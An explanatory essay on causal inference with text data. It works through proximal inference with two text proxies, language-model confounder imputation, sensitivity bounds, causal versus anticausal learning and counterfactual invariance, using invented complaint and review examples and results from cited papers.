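| Method | Notes with extreme probabilities | Average error, weighting by treatment probability | Average error, weighting plus outcome model |
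|---|---|---|---|
| CausalBERT | 31.0% | 1.39 | 0.35 |
| DragonNet | 28.9% | 1.19 | 0.32 |
| Zhou and He's method | 1.5% | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Text rationalization | 10.7% | 0.70 | 0.26 |

Zhou and He's method had by far the fewest extreme probabilities but the largest error in the last column. Better overlap therefore doesn't guarantee a better estimate, since a model can achieve it by discarding confounders. Text rationalization also suits confounders that a few words express. It did worse than using every word when the confounding was spread over the whole document, as a customer's anger may well be.

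### Using two proxies

All the methods so far need the text to contain the confounders. Proximal causal inference instead uses two imperfect indicators of a confounder that nobody recorded. *Proximal Causal Inference with Text Data* (Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith, 2024) gives the example of comparing two kinds of drug for patients with a blood clot after a stroke. A heart condition, atrial fibrillation, may affect both the doctor's choice of drug and how well the clot dissolves. The hospital's tables omit the condition, but notes written before the treatment may contain signs of it.

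For the complaints, let U be the difficulty of the case, which is missing from the data. Before each customer wrote, a branch employee and a call-centre worker had each made a note about the dispute. One classifier reads the branch note and guesses whether the case is hard (V₁), and another does the same for the call-centre note (V₂). The method needs four conditions:

- **Separate errors:** V₁ ⊥ V₂ | U. Among equally difficult cases, one guess gives no information about the other.
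- **No link with the treatment:** V₁ ⊥ T | U. The first guess is related to politeness only through difficulty.
- **No link with the outcome:** V₂ ⊥ Y | T, U. The second guess tells us nothing more about the reply once we know the politeness and the difficulty. This could fail if the clerk reads the call-centre note.
- **Completeness:** the guesses carry enough information about U. If everything has two values, it is enough that both guesses are related to U.

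If the data include other confounders, the conditions have to hold among complaints that are alike in those respects.

Under these conditions there is a function h, called a bridge function, that solves

E[Y | T = t, V₂ = v₂] = Σ h(t, v₁) × P(V₁ = v₁ | T = t, V₂ = v₂)

where the sum is over the values of V₁. Averaging h over everyone then gives the result of the intervention:

E[Y | do(T = t)] = Σ h(t, v₁) × P(V₁ = v₁)

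The earlier table of 1,000 complaints shows how this works. Suppose each classifier is right 80% of the time, and nobody knows which cases are really hard. The records would then contain:

| Tone | Second classifier's guess | Complaints | First classifier guesses "hard" | Quick replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | Simple | 400 | 22.4% | 88.4% |
| Polite | Hard | 160 | 44.0% | 74.0% |
| Not polite | Simple | 160 | 44.0% | 65.0% |
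| Not polite | Hard | 280 | 74.9% | 39.3% |

The first classifier guesses "hard" for 44% of complaints in each of the two middle rows and in the whole dataset. Because its guesses depend only on difficulty, all three groups must also have the same share of truly hard cases. The difference between the rows, 74 − 65 = 9 points, is therefore the true effect, even though the difficulty of each case is unobserved.

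The rows usually won't line up this neatly, which is why the method needs h. Among polite complaints, the share of "hard" guesses is 21.6 points higher in the second row than in the first, and the share of quick replies is 14.4 points lower. At that rate, going from 0% to 100% "hard" guesses would lower the share of quick replies by 14.4/0.216, or about 67 points. This gives h = 103% when the first classifier guesses "simple" and 37% when it guesses "hard". The first value can exceed 100% because h is a step in the calculation, not a real reply rate. Averaging the two values, weighted by the overall shares of "simple" and "hard" guesses, gives 0.56 × 103 + 0.44 × 37, or about 74% again.

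Treating the first classifier's guess as the true difficulty would give an estimated effect of 28 points. The guess is an imperfect measure, so adjusting for it removes only part of the bias, as with the workers' profiles. Chen and colleagues prove that this shortcut is biased in general.

The two proxies also have to come from different texts. If both classifiers use the same note, and that note describes a simple case in alarming terms, both may classify the case as hard, so their errors are no longer independent. If their guesses are always identical, the bridge equation reduces to ordinary adjustment for a single guess, and the estimate is again 28 points.

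Chen and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with a true effect of 1.3:

| Source of the two proxies | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Separate texts, one classifier | 1.304 | 0.004 |
| Separate texts, two classifiers | 1.343 | 0.043 |
| Same text, one classifier | 1.430 | 0.130 |
| Same text, two classifiers | 1.407 | 0.107 |

The 95% confidence intervals included the true effect only when the texts were separate.

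These "texts" were just a few numbers, so Chen and colleagues also used real intensive-care notes with simulated treatments and outcomes. Two language models, Flan-T5 and OLMo, answered yes or no to whether a patient was likely to have a condition. They had no labelled examples to learn from (zero-shot classification), which suits a method meant for confounders nobody has labelled. Using one model for both notes worked less well here than in the simple simulation. Chen and colleagues suspect that Flan-T5 gave similar answers whatever the note contained.

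The odds ratio between the two guesses serves as a check for bad proxies. A ratio close to 1 suggests that at least one guess is uninformative, and a very high ratio suggests that the guesses share errors. With an upper limit of 2, two combinations of notes and conditions passed, and both gave estimates with little bias. Nursing notes paired with radiology notes failed for one heart condition. Some of those patients had other illnesses, such as lung cancer, that affected both notes. The proxies for high blood pressure, which were right only 49% and 52% of the time, also failed.

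An upper limit of 2 can reject good proxies too. In the complaint example, the odds that the first classifier guesses "hard" are 280 to 160 when the second also does, and 160 to 400 when it doesn't. The odds ratio is about 4.4, even though the proxies meet every condition exactly. Two accurate classifiers often agree because both are right. Chen and colleagues let the analyst choose the limit, which requires judging how much agreement the hidden confounder alone could produce.

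Two proxies for an author's mood or intention are harder to find. The complaint itself is unsuitable because the method assumes that the notes affect only the classifiers' guesses, and a complaint also affects the clerk who reads it. Chen and colleagues suggest that separate posts by one person could work in other settings. But a customer's earlier messages reflect the same education and writing style as well as any lasting anger, so classifiers may misread them in the same way. The method also assumes a single hidden confounder with two values, and Chen and colleagues leave to future work the case where readers' perceptions differ from the writer's intent.

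### Can a language model fill in the missing confounder?

*Mitigating Hidden Confounding by Progressive Confounder Imputation via Large Language Models* (2025) proposes ProCI, a method that needs no proxies. ProCI gives a language model descriptions of the recorded variables and prompts it to suggest a confounder that may be missing. For a well-known dataset on job training, the suggestions included access to childcare, a criminal record and employment history. The model then selects a plausible distribution for the new variable and sets its parameters for each person based on their recorded traits, treatment and outcome. A program draws each person's value from the resulting distribution.

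ProCI next prompts the model to predict what would have happened to each person under the other treatment. The process stops if the treatment is statistically independent of the resulting outcomes, given the recorded and invented variables. Otherwise, the model invents another confounder.

Using a model to guess a missing confounder can't recover facts that the data lack. A model may correctly predict that childcare affects who attends a course, but it can't determine whether a particular trainee had childcare. Its guess is a function of what the dataset already contains, plus random noise. Using the outcome to make the guess can also distort the estimated effect. If the model guessed "good childcare" for everyone who found a job and "poor childcare" for everyone who didn't, people with the same guess would all have the same outcome, so comparing them would make any training course look useless.

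The stopping test doesn't solve this, because the model made up half the outcomes the test examines. ProCI's justification is that the information in a language model may cover all the relevant confounders, but that is close to assuming the conclusion.

The paper reports consistent improvements, but its own table is more mixed. These are the errors in the estimated effect of job training, measured on people held out from the analysis:

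| Estimator | Without ProCI | With GPT-4o | With DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-learner | 0.088 | 0.083 | 0.071 |
| Propensity matching | 0.126 | 0.113 | 0.129 |
| TARNet | 0.147 | 0.322 | 0.066 |
| CFR-Wass | 0.149 | 0.040 | 0.114 |
| ESCFR | 0.225 | 0.323 | 0.129 |

GPT-4o's suggestions more than doubled the error in one estimate and cut it by almost three quarters in another. DeepSeek-R1's suggestions did better, improving four of the five estimates. Newer models would probably suggest better variables, but they would have no more information about the individual trainees. The suggestions seem most useful as a list of variables to measure in the next study.

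*LLM-Driven Treatment Effect Estimation Under Inference Time Text Confounding* uses a language model more safely, because the model doesn't have to guess any confounders. It considers a hospital that has full records of past patients and a medical chatbot that will know only what a new patient types. The method first estimates treatment effects from the full records. A language model then writes the description that each past patient might have given, and a second model learns how the effects vary with these descriptions. But the method works only if the hospital has recorded the confounders.

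### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

When a confounder is missing for good, an analyst can still calculate how much damage it could do. Suppose a hidden trait adds γ points to the chance of a quick reply, whatever the tone, and is more common among polite customers by a proportion δ. The comparison between polite and other complaints then gives

Estimate = true effect + γ × δ

If the trait adds 8 points and is 25 percentage points more common among polite writers, the bias is 8 × 0.25 = 2 points. Subtracting it would reduce an estimate of 10 to 8 and an estimate of 2 to 0. If the analyst has adjusted for other variables, δ is the difference in prevalence that remains after that adjustment.

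The invented complaints can be used to check the formula. Simple cases are 58 percentage points more common among polite customers, and a simple case raises the rate of quick replies by 40 points for polite complaints and 50 for the rest. The bias should therefore be between 23 and 29 points. It is actually 27, the raw 36 points minus the true 9.

Pryzant and colleagues estimated an effect of 10.3 points for real complaints. A hidden trait worth 40 points would explain the whole estimate if it were 26 percentage points more common among polite customers. A trait worth 10 points couldn't do so even if every polite customer had it and nobody else did. It helps if an analyst can argue that no hidden trait is worth as much as 40 points, but the argument has to come from knowledge of the complaints process, because the data contain no information about the trait.

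Lin and colleagues extend this reasoning to text, where the omitted variable may be content that a model failed to capture. They distinguish the isolated effect of a property from its natural effect, which also includes the effects of whatever tends to accompany the property. If the complaints show how difficult each case is, politeness in the invented data has a natural effect of 36 points and an isolated effect of 9. The isolated effect also depends on which texts we average over. It is 6.4 points among the polite complaints, which include more simple cases. Averaging over only the polite complaints requires less overlap, because each polite complaint needs an impolite counterpart but not the reverse.

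The earlier bound on the bias depends on σ and ν. Lin and colleagues use "fidelity" for σ², the average squared error in predicting the outcome. Overlap, ν², is the average squared weight that the analysis gives to a text, and texts whose tone is unusual for their content get large weights. If a text has a 50% chance of being polite given everything else about it, the squared weight averages 4 across texts of that kind. If the chance is 1%, the average is 101. Lower values are better for both measures.

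The robustness value is the size of the estimate divided by σν. It measures how much explanatory power the representation could have lost before the sign of the effect is in doubt. Lin and colleagues tested these measures on Amazon reviews with simulated helpfulness votes. As they increased the number of word categories they adjusted for from two to nine, the estimates moved towards the true effects, fidelity improved, overlap got worse, and the robustness value rose.

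A harder test used Reddit posts by people who had taken one of two weight-loss drugs, semaglutide or tirzepatide. The outcome was whether the writer had lost more than 5% of their starting weight, and a clinical trial supplied the true difference between the drugs. Lin and colleagues tried many ways of representing the posts. Almost all gave estimates with the right sign, but every 95% confidence interval included both the true effect and zero. Several estimates of ν² were negative, probably because of noise, since ν² is an average of squares and cannot be negative.

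Two of the representations gave estimates close to the trial's result, but one had a high robustness value and the other a middling one. A third also had a high robustness value but underestimated the effect. The robustness value therefore indicates how much omission an estimate can withstand, not how accurate it is.

To judge whether a robustness value is large enough, Lin and colleagues removed information and measured the loss of explanatory power. They dropped word categories such as exercise and healing, then masked drug names, body weights and words such as "gain" and "loss". An omission as serious as the masking would still have left the best-performing estimate positive. This result is encouraging about omitted content, but it doesn't make up for the wide confidence interval.

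Removing observed information to estimate the effect of an unobserved confounder helps only if the two are similar. People who post about a weight-loss drug may have chosen it because of their income, insurance or health without saying so. Removing words about foreclosure from complaints would show how much that topic matters, but not how much a clerk's reply depends on the account history on the screen.

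## Does the text cause the label or the label the text?

Someone can train a model to label complaints without knowing what politeness causes, but the relationship it learns between words and labels must still hold when the complaints come from another company. That depends partly on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. An annotator reads a text and then labels it, so the text causes the label. When a writer sets out to express a given label, the label causes the text. Many star ratings fit neither description well, because the reviewer's opinion influences both the words and the stars.

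### Two directions of prediction

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes causal learning, in which a model predicts an effect from its cause (X → Y, where X is the input and Y the label), from anticausal learning, in which it predicts a cause from its effect (Y → X). The paper's example of anticausal learning is recognising handwritten digits. A person intends to write a 7, and the intention moves the hand that produces the image. The analysis assumes no unobserved confounders.

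Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, applied the distinction between causal and anticausal learning to language. They tell cause from effect by imagining an intervention. If someone edits a sentence before a linguist tags its nouns, the tags may change, but editing the tags afterwards does not change the sentence. Tagging, parsing and summarisation are therefore causal tasks. If researchers ask a crowd worker to write an angry message, predicting that instruction from the message is anticausal.

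The causal direction of the same task can differ between datasets. For the question-answering dataset SQuAD, annotators read a text containing the answer and wrote a question to fit it, so predicting the answer is anticausal. For Natural Questions, people's search queries came before the answers, so predicting the answer is causal. Intent classification is anticausal if writers state their intent before writing, and causal if other people infer it from the text.

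Jin and colleagues classify review sentiment as anticausal, because a sentiment led the author to write the review. Eisenstein calls the distinction "somewhat vexed", because one can often frame a task either by what the writer had in mind or by what the annotator concluded from reading. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) raises the same issue for images in a closing dialogue between two students. One of them rejects Schölkopf's account of handwritten digits, arguing that image classifiers predict annotations, which people produce by looking at the pixels. Much of this disagreement disappears once we specify whose label it is, since the digit the writer intended came before the image and the digit an annotator reported came after it.

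### Independent causal mechanisms

The direction matters because of the principle of independent causal mechanisms. Under this principle, the process that generates a cause, P(C), contains no information about the process that turns the cause into its effect, P(E | C), and either can change without the other. For instance, knowing how one person asks questions doesn't help us predict how a stranger will answer them. Jin and colleagues note that this independence can fail in a classroom, where the person asking may adjust the question to suit the person answering.

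The principle implies that unlabelled texts should help mainly in the anticausal direction. Suppose annoyed reviewers write "still broken" in 60% of their reviews and pleased ones in 20%, and each reviewer's label records their mood exactly. If half of a shop's reviewers are annoyed, the phrase appears in 40% of its reviews, and annoyed reviewers wrote 75% of the reviews containing it (0.3/0.4).

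A second shop has no labels, but the phrase appears in 28% of its reviews. If annoyed people use the phrase in 60% of their reviews and everyone else in 20%, as at the first shop, then the share who are annoyed, p, satisfies 0.6p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.28, so p = 20%. Without any new labels, we can correct the classifier's estimate of the chance that a review with the phrase comes from an annoyed person to 0.12/0.28, or 43%.

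If strangers supply the labels, the 28% indicates only how often they will see the phrase, not how they will interpret it. *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) restricts its theory to the anticausal direction for this reason. Even in that direction, the calculation works only if annoyed and pleased people use the phrase at different rates. It would fail for "Great, another update" in the earlier example, because both groups were equally likely to post it.

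Within a single shop, unlabelled reviews can help in a similar way. If the two moods produce two clusters of wording, a few labels may be enough to match each cluster to its mood. Using unlabelled texts alongside labelled ones is called semi-supervised learning.

The second prediction is that domain adaptation should work better for causal tasks, because the relationship from text to label should stay the same when the mix of texts changes. Domain adaptation here means adjusting a trained model with a small labelled sample from a new source.

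### Does language data follow the principle?

If the principle holds, describing the cause first and then the effect should take less space than the reverse:

L(C) + L(E | C) ≤ L(E) + L(C | E)

where L is the length of the shortest description. Nobody can compute this exactly, so Jin and colleagues approximated it for translations, where the original is the cause. They trained models on the first part of the data and used them to predict the next part. Each sentence cost −log₂ p bits, where p was its predicted probability.

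| Original and translation | Original first (kilobits) | Translation first (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 2,080 | 2,427 |
| Spanish to English | 3,403 | 3,590 |
| English to French | 524 | 590 |
| French to English | 759 | 703 |
| Spanish to French | 759 | 811 |
| French to Spanish | 721 | 761 |

In five of the six datasets, the description was shorter when it started with the original text. Coin tosses would do at least that well 11% of the time. For the English–French pair, starting with English was shorter whichever language was the original, so one of the five successes may reflect the languages or the models rather than the causal direction. For the other two pairs, the shorter direction reversed when the original language changed, as predicted. Jin and colleagues suggest that small datasets, or confounding through shared grammar and meaning, could explain the one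 failure.

They also ran an experiment in which they controlled the causal direction. They encrypted English sentences by moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet, then added noise to whichever version they chose as the effect. Semi-supervised learning raised scores by 2 to 4 points in the causal direction and by 38 in the anticausal direction, on a 100-point scale of overlap with the correct answer. The extra training consisted of removing noise from text, which may have favoured the anticausal task, since only that task requires undoing noise.

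To see whether the pattern held more widely, they collected results from published studies:

| Average improvement (standard deviation) | Causal tasks | Anticausal tasks | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-supervised learning | 0.04 (4.23), 55 results | 1.70 (2.05), 50 results | 0.011 |
| Domain adaptation | 5.18 (6.57), 22 results | 1.26 (1.79), 11 results | 0.023 |

Both differences match the predictions, but this comparison is observational. The causal group includes tasks such as parsing and summarisation, while the anticausal group includes tasks such as review sentiment, so the groups differ in much besides causal direction. Jin and colleagues warn that selection bias and the amount of research on each task could have exaggerated the contrast. Unlabelled data must also have helped some causal tasks considerably and harmed others, since the mean gain was 0.04 with a standard deviation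 of 4.23.

A 5-point gain from adaptation is compatible with a stable relationship between text and label but doesn't demonstrate one. If the relationship stayed the same, a perfectly trained model would gain nothing from adapting. But a model trained on limited data can gain because, as Schölkopf and colleagues point out, it fits best where its training inputs were common.

These figures are now mostly of historical interest. The methods behind them, such as training a model on its own labels for new texts, predate today's large language models, which have already learned from vast amounts of unlabelled text.

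Jin and colleagues add that confounding would blur the contrast between the two directions. They also expect semi-supervised learning to help when a task is anticausal "or confounded". An improvement from unlabelled data is therefore evidence against a purely causal task, but it can't show whether the label caused the text or something else caused both.

### Can the wording of a review reveal which came first?

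Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, tried to sort individual reviews by direction. They reason that some customers describe an experience, weigh up its good and bad points, and then choose a rating, while others choose a rating on instinct and then justify it. According to the peak-end rule in psychology, people's quick judgements of an experience depend mostly on its most intense moment and its end. Lyu and colleagues therefore scored the sentiment of each sentence from 1 to 5 and compared the star rating, y, with two averages:

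λ₁ = |y − (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n|

λ₂ = |y − (s_peak + sₙ)/2|

Here s₁ to sₙ are the sentence scores, and s_peak is the score furthest from the neutral value of 3. A review counted as review-first if λ₁ was smaller and as rating-first if λ₂ was smaller. Of the 34,851 Yelp reviews, 56% counted as review-first, as did 54% of 2,582 Amazon reviews and 39% of 9,696 app reviews.

The test has to put every review in one of two groups, so it could produce a nearly even split even if it measured nothing. Yelp also asks customers for the stars before the text, which makes it less likely that the review came first in most cases, though customers may plan a review before they open the form.

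The classification can depend on one sentence's score. In one of Lyu and colleagues' examples, a four-star review ends with a friendly tip to ask for extra dipping sauce. The software scored the five sentences 4.57, 4.67, 4.53, 4.20 and 1.60, apparently misclassifying the tip as a complaint. The plain average is 3.91 and the peak-end average is 3.14, so the review counts as review-first. If the tip had scored a neutral 3, the averages would have been 4.19 and 3.84, and the review would have counted as rating-first.

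A larger problem is that the peak-end rule describes which moments shape a judgement, not whether someone writes before rating. A customer who remembers mainly the worst moment and the end of the meal could still write the review first. Lyu and colleagues couldn't ask the reviewers which they did first, so they had no true answers to check against.

They do offer indirect support from language models. They gave models 1,000 Yelp reviews with one of two stories: that the customer wrote the review and then chose the stars, or the reverse. These are the F1 scores for predicting the rating:

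| Reviews | Model | "Review came first" | "Rating came first" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classed as review-first | GPT-3.5 | 60.6 | 52.9 |
| Classed as review-first | GPT-4 | 54.2 | 58.6 |
| Classed as rating-first | GPT-3.5 | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| Classed as rating-first | GPT-4 | 72.5 | 76.8 |

Lyu and colleagues argue that their two processes are plausible because matching prompts succeeded. But the matching story helped GPT-3.5 only with the first group and GPT-4 only with the second. GPT-4 did better with the rating-first story for both groups, so its scores are weak evidence of how customers wrote the reviews.

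A platform can choose whether to ask reviewers for the rating or the text first. In *Review First or Rate First*, Qahri-Saremi, Kordzadeh and Turel (2026) ran four randomised experiments with 1,101 participants to test whether this order affects what reviewers do. They report that such a small change can improve the quality of reviews. Two platforms with the same customers might therefore have different relationships between review text and star ratings.

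### When an annotator guesses the author's rating

Annotators sometimes try to work out what rating the author gave. *Psychologically-Inspired Causal Prompts* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a third mechanism, alongside the review shaping the rating and the rating shaping the review. The text causes the label, as in any annotation, but the annotator is guessing what the author thought.

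Researchers gave a version of GPT-3 10,000 Yelp reviews and a prompt for each of the three mechanisms. The three predicted ratings were the same for 80% of the reviews, though in a quarter of those cases all three were wrong. One review on which the predictions differed was by a customer who hadn't eaten at the restaurant but had seen Bill Clinton apparently enjoying a meal there. The model correctly predicted five stars when told to guess the author's rating, but predicted one star with the other two prompts. Overall accuracy was similar for all three prompts, so asking the model to guess the author's rating wasn't better in general.

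As with other labels supplied by readers, an annotator who knows the author's situation can introduce confounding between the label and the text as a whole. A randomly assigned stranger may guess wrongly without introducing this confounding.

### When neither causes the other

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach argued that if two things vary together, one causes the other or a third thing causes both. *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2020) describes medical images whose labels come from a separate laboratory test. Breaking the camera's sensor would change the image but not the diagnosis, and altering the recorded diagnosis wouldn't change the image. Similarly, a customer's opinion can cause both the words of a review and its star rating, and once the opinion is formed, changing either one needn't change the other.

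*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) proposes that inputs and labels are generally both effects of hidden variables, and that the input causing the label and the label causing the input are special cases. We can treat whichever of the two records the hidden variable almost without error as the cause.

Star ratings probably don't record opinions very accurately. *Fault of Our Stars* (2026) found that the rating and the sentiment of the text disagreed in 18.6% of visitors' reviews. Most of the mismatches followed two patterns, which the paper calls the "Conservative Rater" and the "Obligatory 5-Star". People's rating habits thus seem to affect the stars without affecting the words in the same way. A study of more than 600,000 reviews of American schools, *Using Text-Based Causal Inference to Disentangle Factors Influencing Online Review Ratings* (Li, Culotta and Mattei, 2026), also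 fits the common-cause account. It treats what parents mention as a proxy for the school's real attributes. Bad management at a school would then cause both complaints about its administration and low ratings.

A two-way classification fails when neither direction gives a stable relationship. In the two-shop example, this happens if the stars misrepresent a reviewer's mood 20% of the time, regardless of the mood or what the reviewer wrote, and the shops differ only in their share of annoyed reviewers.

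| | First shop | Second shop |
|---|---|---|
| Annoyed reviewers | 50% | 20% |
| Reviews with "still broken" that have low stars | 65% | 46% |
| Low-star reviews that contain "still broken" | 52% | 40% |

The second row would stay the same if the text caused the label, and the third row would stay the same if the label caused the text. Both rows change, even though people in each mood write and rate exactly as before.

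Using the wrong correction can produce a large error. At the first shop, the phrase appears in 52% of low-star reviews and 28% of high-star ones. An analyst who assumes that the stars cause the text will expect the same rates at the second shop. The phrase appears in 28% of all reviews there, so the earlier calculation gives a low-star share of zero, when the true share is 32%.

A label can also cause the text while something else influences both, as in the hospital example. *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning* (2025) includes such a confounder in its graph of the anticausal setting.

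Schölkopf and colleagues explain that with only two variables and no limits on how noise enters, nobody can infer even the direction of causation from the data. Some researchers add assumptions and compare the description lengths of candidate causal structures, including one with a hidden common cause. Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2019) did this in *We Are Not Your Real Parents* to distinguish causation from confounding. The comparison has to penalise complicated explanations, because a "hidden cause" that copied the input would always fit.

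Que, Matsushima and Yamanishi (2026), in *LNML-based Causal Discovery with Latent Confounders*, extend the approach to networks of many variables with nonlinear relationships. They prove that when a hidden cause affects two variables, the possible gap between the description lengths for X → Y and Y → X shrinks as its effects on the two become more alike. A near tie may be a sign of confounding, but a test limited to the two directions would return the slightly shorter one. In their experiments, the method recovered directed relationships but had trouble identifying hidden confounders. They worked with numerical variables, and a review is much harder to describe compactly. For text, it is probably more informative to ask who supplied the label and what that person knew.

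### What happens when datasets mix the two

Developers of translation systems commonly ignore direction, pooling sentence pairs regardless of which side was written first. Translated text tends to be simpler and more explicit than original text. *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets* (2019) examined test sets in which half of the source sentences were themselves translations. Including these translated sentences inflated human ratings of translation systems and sometimes changed which system ranked higher. *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2019) recommends leaving such sentences out of test sets.

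*Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT* (2019) instead keeps all the training data but treats original and translated text as separate languages. It notes that sometimes neither side of a pair is original, because translators produced both from a third language. The two sides then have a common cause, which is unobserved if the third version is missing from the dataset.

Pooling labels from authors and readers creates a similar problem. If half of the labels for "Great, another update" came from authors and half from random strangers, the share of negative labels would fall from 75% in the first forum to 45% in the second. An engineer who saw only the pooled labels couldn't tell that the whole change came from the authors' labels.

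Jin and colleagues advise dataset builders to record the causal direction of every example, so that later users can treat the two directions differently. The record should also state whether the annotator knew the author or the situation, since "text first" applies whether the annotator was a stranger or a member of the same forum as the author.

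## When does ignoring a recorded attribute make a model robust?

A dataset may record an attribute, such as a reviewer's gender or a film's genre, that an analyst thinks should not influence a model's predictions. Ignoring this nuisance attribute, Z, improves predictions on new data if Z is linked to the label only through confounding or selection. It makes predictions worse if Z is part of what the text means, as the word "not" usually is. The main training method also assumes that the rest of the text varies independently of Z, which is doubtful because authors choose tone and content together.

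### When the recorded attribute is the confounder

The simplest case is a confounder that the training data record. Landeiro and Culotta (2018), in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, adapt the adjustment formula to this case, extending a method they first published in 2016:

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

The classifier learns to predict the label from the text and Z together. For a new text, whose Z is unknown, it makes one prediction for each value of Z and averages them, weighted by how common each value was in the training data.

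Suppose we want to predict whether Twitter users live in New York or Los Angeles. Half of the users in the training data are women, and 90% of the men and 10% of the women live in New York. The word "makeup" is related to the city only through gender, and 80% of the people who use it are women. An ordinary classifier would give someone who uses the word a 26% chance of living in New York (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9). The adjusted classifier gives 50% (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9), the same as for anyone else, so the word doesn't affect its prediction.

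Landeiro and Culotta tried this on 6,000 Twitter users, whose gender they inferred from first names. They made the classifier rely more on the gender columns by giving those columns larger values, which left gendered words with weights close to zero. This version was about 20 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary classifier when the link between gender and city changed greatly between training and testing, and at most about 2 points less accurate when the link stayed the same.

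Such changes also happen without an experimenter. Landeiro and Culotta predicted the party of Canadian members of parliament from their speeches, first when the Liberals governed and later when the Conservatives did. A classifier trained on the first parliament can treat the language of opposition as the language of Conservatives. Training on a small balanced sample worked best when only five examples from the later parliament were available, but the adjusted classifier did better once there were 58.

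The method needs accurate records of the confounder. Adjusting for gender raised the F1 score on Twitter from 0.78 to 0.82, but the gain shrank as Landeiro and Culotta added errors to the gender column. Adjustment can also be unnecessary. On Yelp reviews, adjusting for the reviewer's gender slightly reduced accuracy, probably because the reviews contained few clues to gender.

### Counterfactual invariance

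The method in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) requires a record of the attribute Z, but not of whatever links Z to the label. In one of the paper's examples, a model predicts from a review's text how helpful other shoppers will find it. Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" changes the prediction, even though the analyst thinks sentiment shouldn't matter.

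They call a model f counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′

where X(z) is the text as it would have been if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. The condition applies to each text separately. A model that raises its prediction for one review and lowers it for another when the sentiment changes isn't invariant, even if the average stays the same.

Veitch and colleagues divide the text into three parts. When the text causes the label, these are:

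- **The Z-free part, X₀:** Z does not affect it, but it may affect the label. A shoe's measurements could belong here.
- **The label-irrelevant part:** Z affects it, but it doesn't affect the label. If shoppers pay no attention to adjectives such as "great", those adjectives belong here.
- **The shared part:** Z affects it and it affects the label. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which shoppers then find more helpful.

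When the label causes the text, the parts differ in whether the label, Z or both influenced them. In either case, an invariant model is one that depends only on X₀. The parts may be as abstract as topic or writing quality, and nobody has to mark them in a sentence.

Z and the label can also be associated through confounding or selection. People who review books may be more cheerful than people who review clothes, and people who read book reviews may be readier to vote them helpful. The type of product would then be a hidden common cause, U, of cheerfulness and helpfulness votes. Selection works as in the earlier archive of complaints. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films get that many, horror will be associated with high ratings.

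The association is purely spurious if

Y ⊥ X | X₀, Z

That is, once we know the Z-free part and Z, the rest of the text adds no information about the label. The enthusiastic reviewer's extra detail breaks this condition because it makes the review more helpful.

### From the definition to a training penalty

Nobody observes the same review written with both sentiments, so a dataset can't directly show whether a model is invariant. Veitch and colleagues instead derive patterns that an invariant model's predictions must show in ordinary data:

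| How the data arose | What an invariant model must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Text causes label; confounding, no selection | f(X) ⊥ Z |
| Text causes label; selection, no confounding, purely spurious association | f(X) ⊥ Z given Y |
| Label causes text | f(X) ⊥ Z given Y |

The conditions differ because the label's position on the path between X₀ and Z differs. In the confounded case in the first row, the path is X₀ → Y ← U → Z. The label is a collider, so X₀ and Z are independent until we compare texts with the same label. When the label causes the text, the path is X₀ ← Y ← U → Z, and comparing texts with the same label blocks it.

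Using the wrong condition can penalise a perfect model. Suppose a film's rating causes the text of its review, and X₀ reveals the rating exactly. If 70% of romances and 30% of horror films get high ratings, a model that is always right will predict high ratings at those same rates. It satisfies the condition in the last row, but not f(X) ⊥ Z. If the two genres are equally common, a model would have to get at least a fifth of the reviews wrong to satisfy f(X) ⊥ Z.

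To enforce a condition, Veitch and colleagues add a penalty to the usual training error, multiplied by a chosen strength λ. When Z and Y each have two values, the penalties are:

Marginal penalty = MMD[f(X) when Z = 0, f(X) when Z = 1]

Conditional penalty = the same quantity among texts with Y = 0, plus the same quantity among texts with Y = 1

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the largest gap between the two groups' averages that any function from a chosen family can produce. The penalties use only Z, Y and the model's predictions, so training doesn't require rewritten texts or a record of U.

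### What the guarantee covers

Veitch and colleagues also prove a result about new data. The causal relationships and the overall distribution of labels must stay the same, while the distribution of the hidden common cause or the selection rule may change. The most accurate invariant model for the training data is then also the most accurate invariant model for the new data, provided that one of these holds:

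- The label causes the text.
- The text causes the label, there is selection but no confounding, and the association is purely spurious.
- The text causes the label, there is confounding but no selection, the association is purely spurious, and effects are additive: Y = g(X₀) + h(U) + noise.

Additivity means that the hidden cause shifts the label by the same amount whatever X₀ is. To see why this matters, suppose that product type is unrecorded, and that half of book reviews and half of clothing reviews are detailed. Readers of book reviews like detail, while people shopping for clothes prefer brevity.

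| Reviews | Detailed reviews marked helpful | Brief reviews marked helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 80% | 40% |
| Clothes | 50% | 70% |
| Training site (80% books) | 74% | 46% |
| New site (20% books) | 56% | 64% |

The overall share of helpful reviews is 60% on both sites. A model that ignores sentiment and uses only the level of detail is invariant, but it learns that detailed reviews are more helpful, which is false on the new site. If the effects were additive, a different mix of products would raise or lower both columns equally, and requiring the overall share to stay the same would rule out even that shift.

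The guarantee is only relative to other invariant models, and a model that isn't invariant may be better everywhere. Suppose reviewers use the word "terrifying" whenever they like a horror film and never otherwise. The word then indicates a high rating on every site, but an invariant model has to ignore it because genre influences its use. Veitch and colleagues show that the invariant model also has the best worst-case performance if the association is purely spurious and each value of Z occurs with more than one label.

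### How well did the penalties work?

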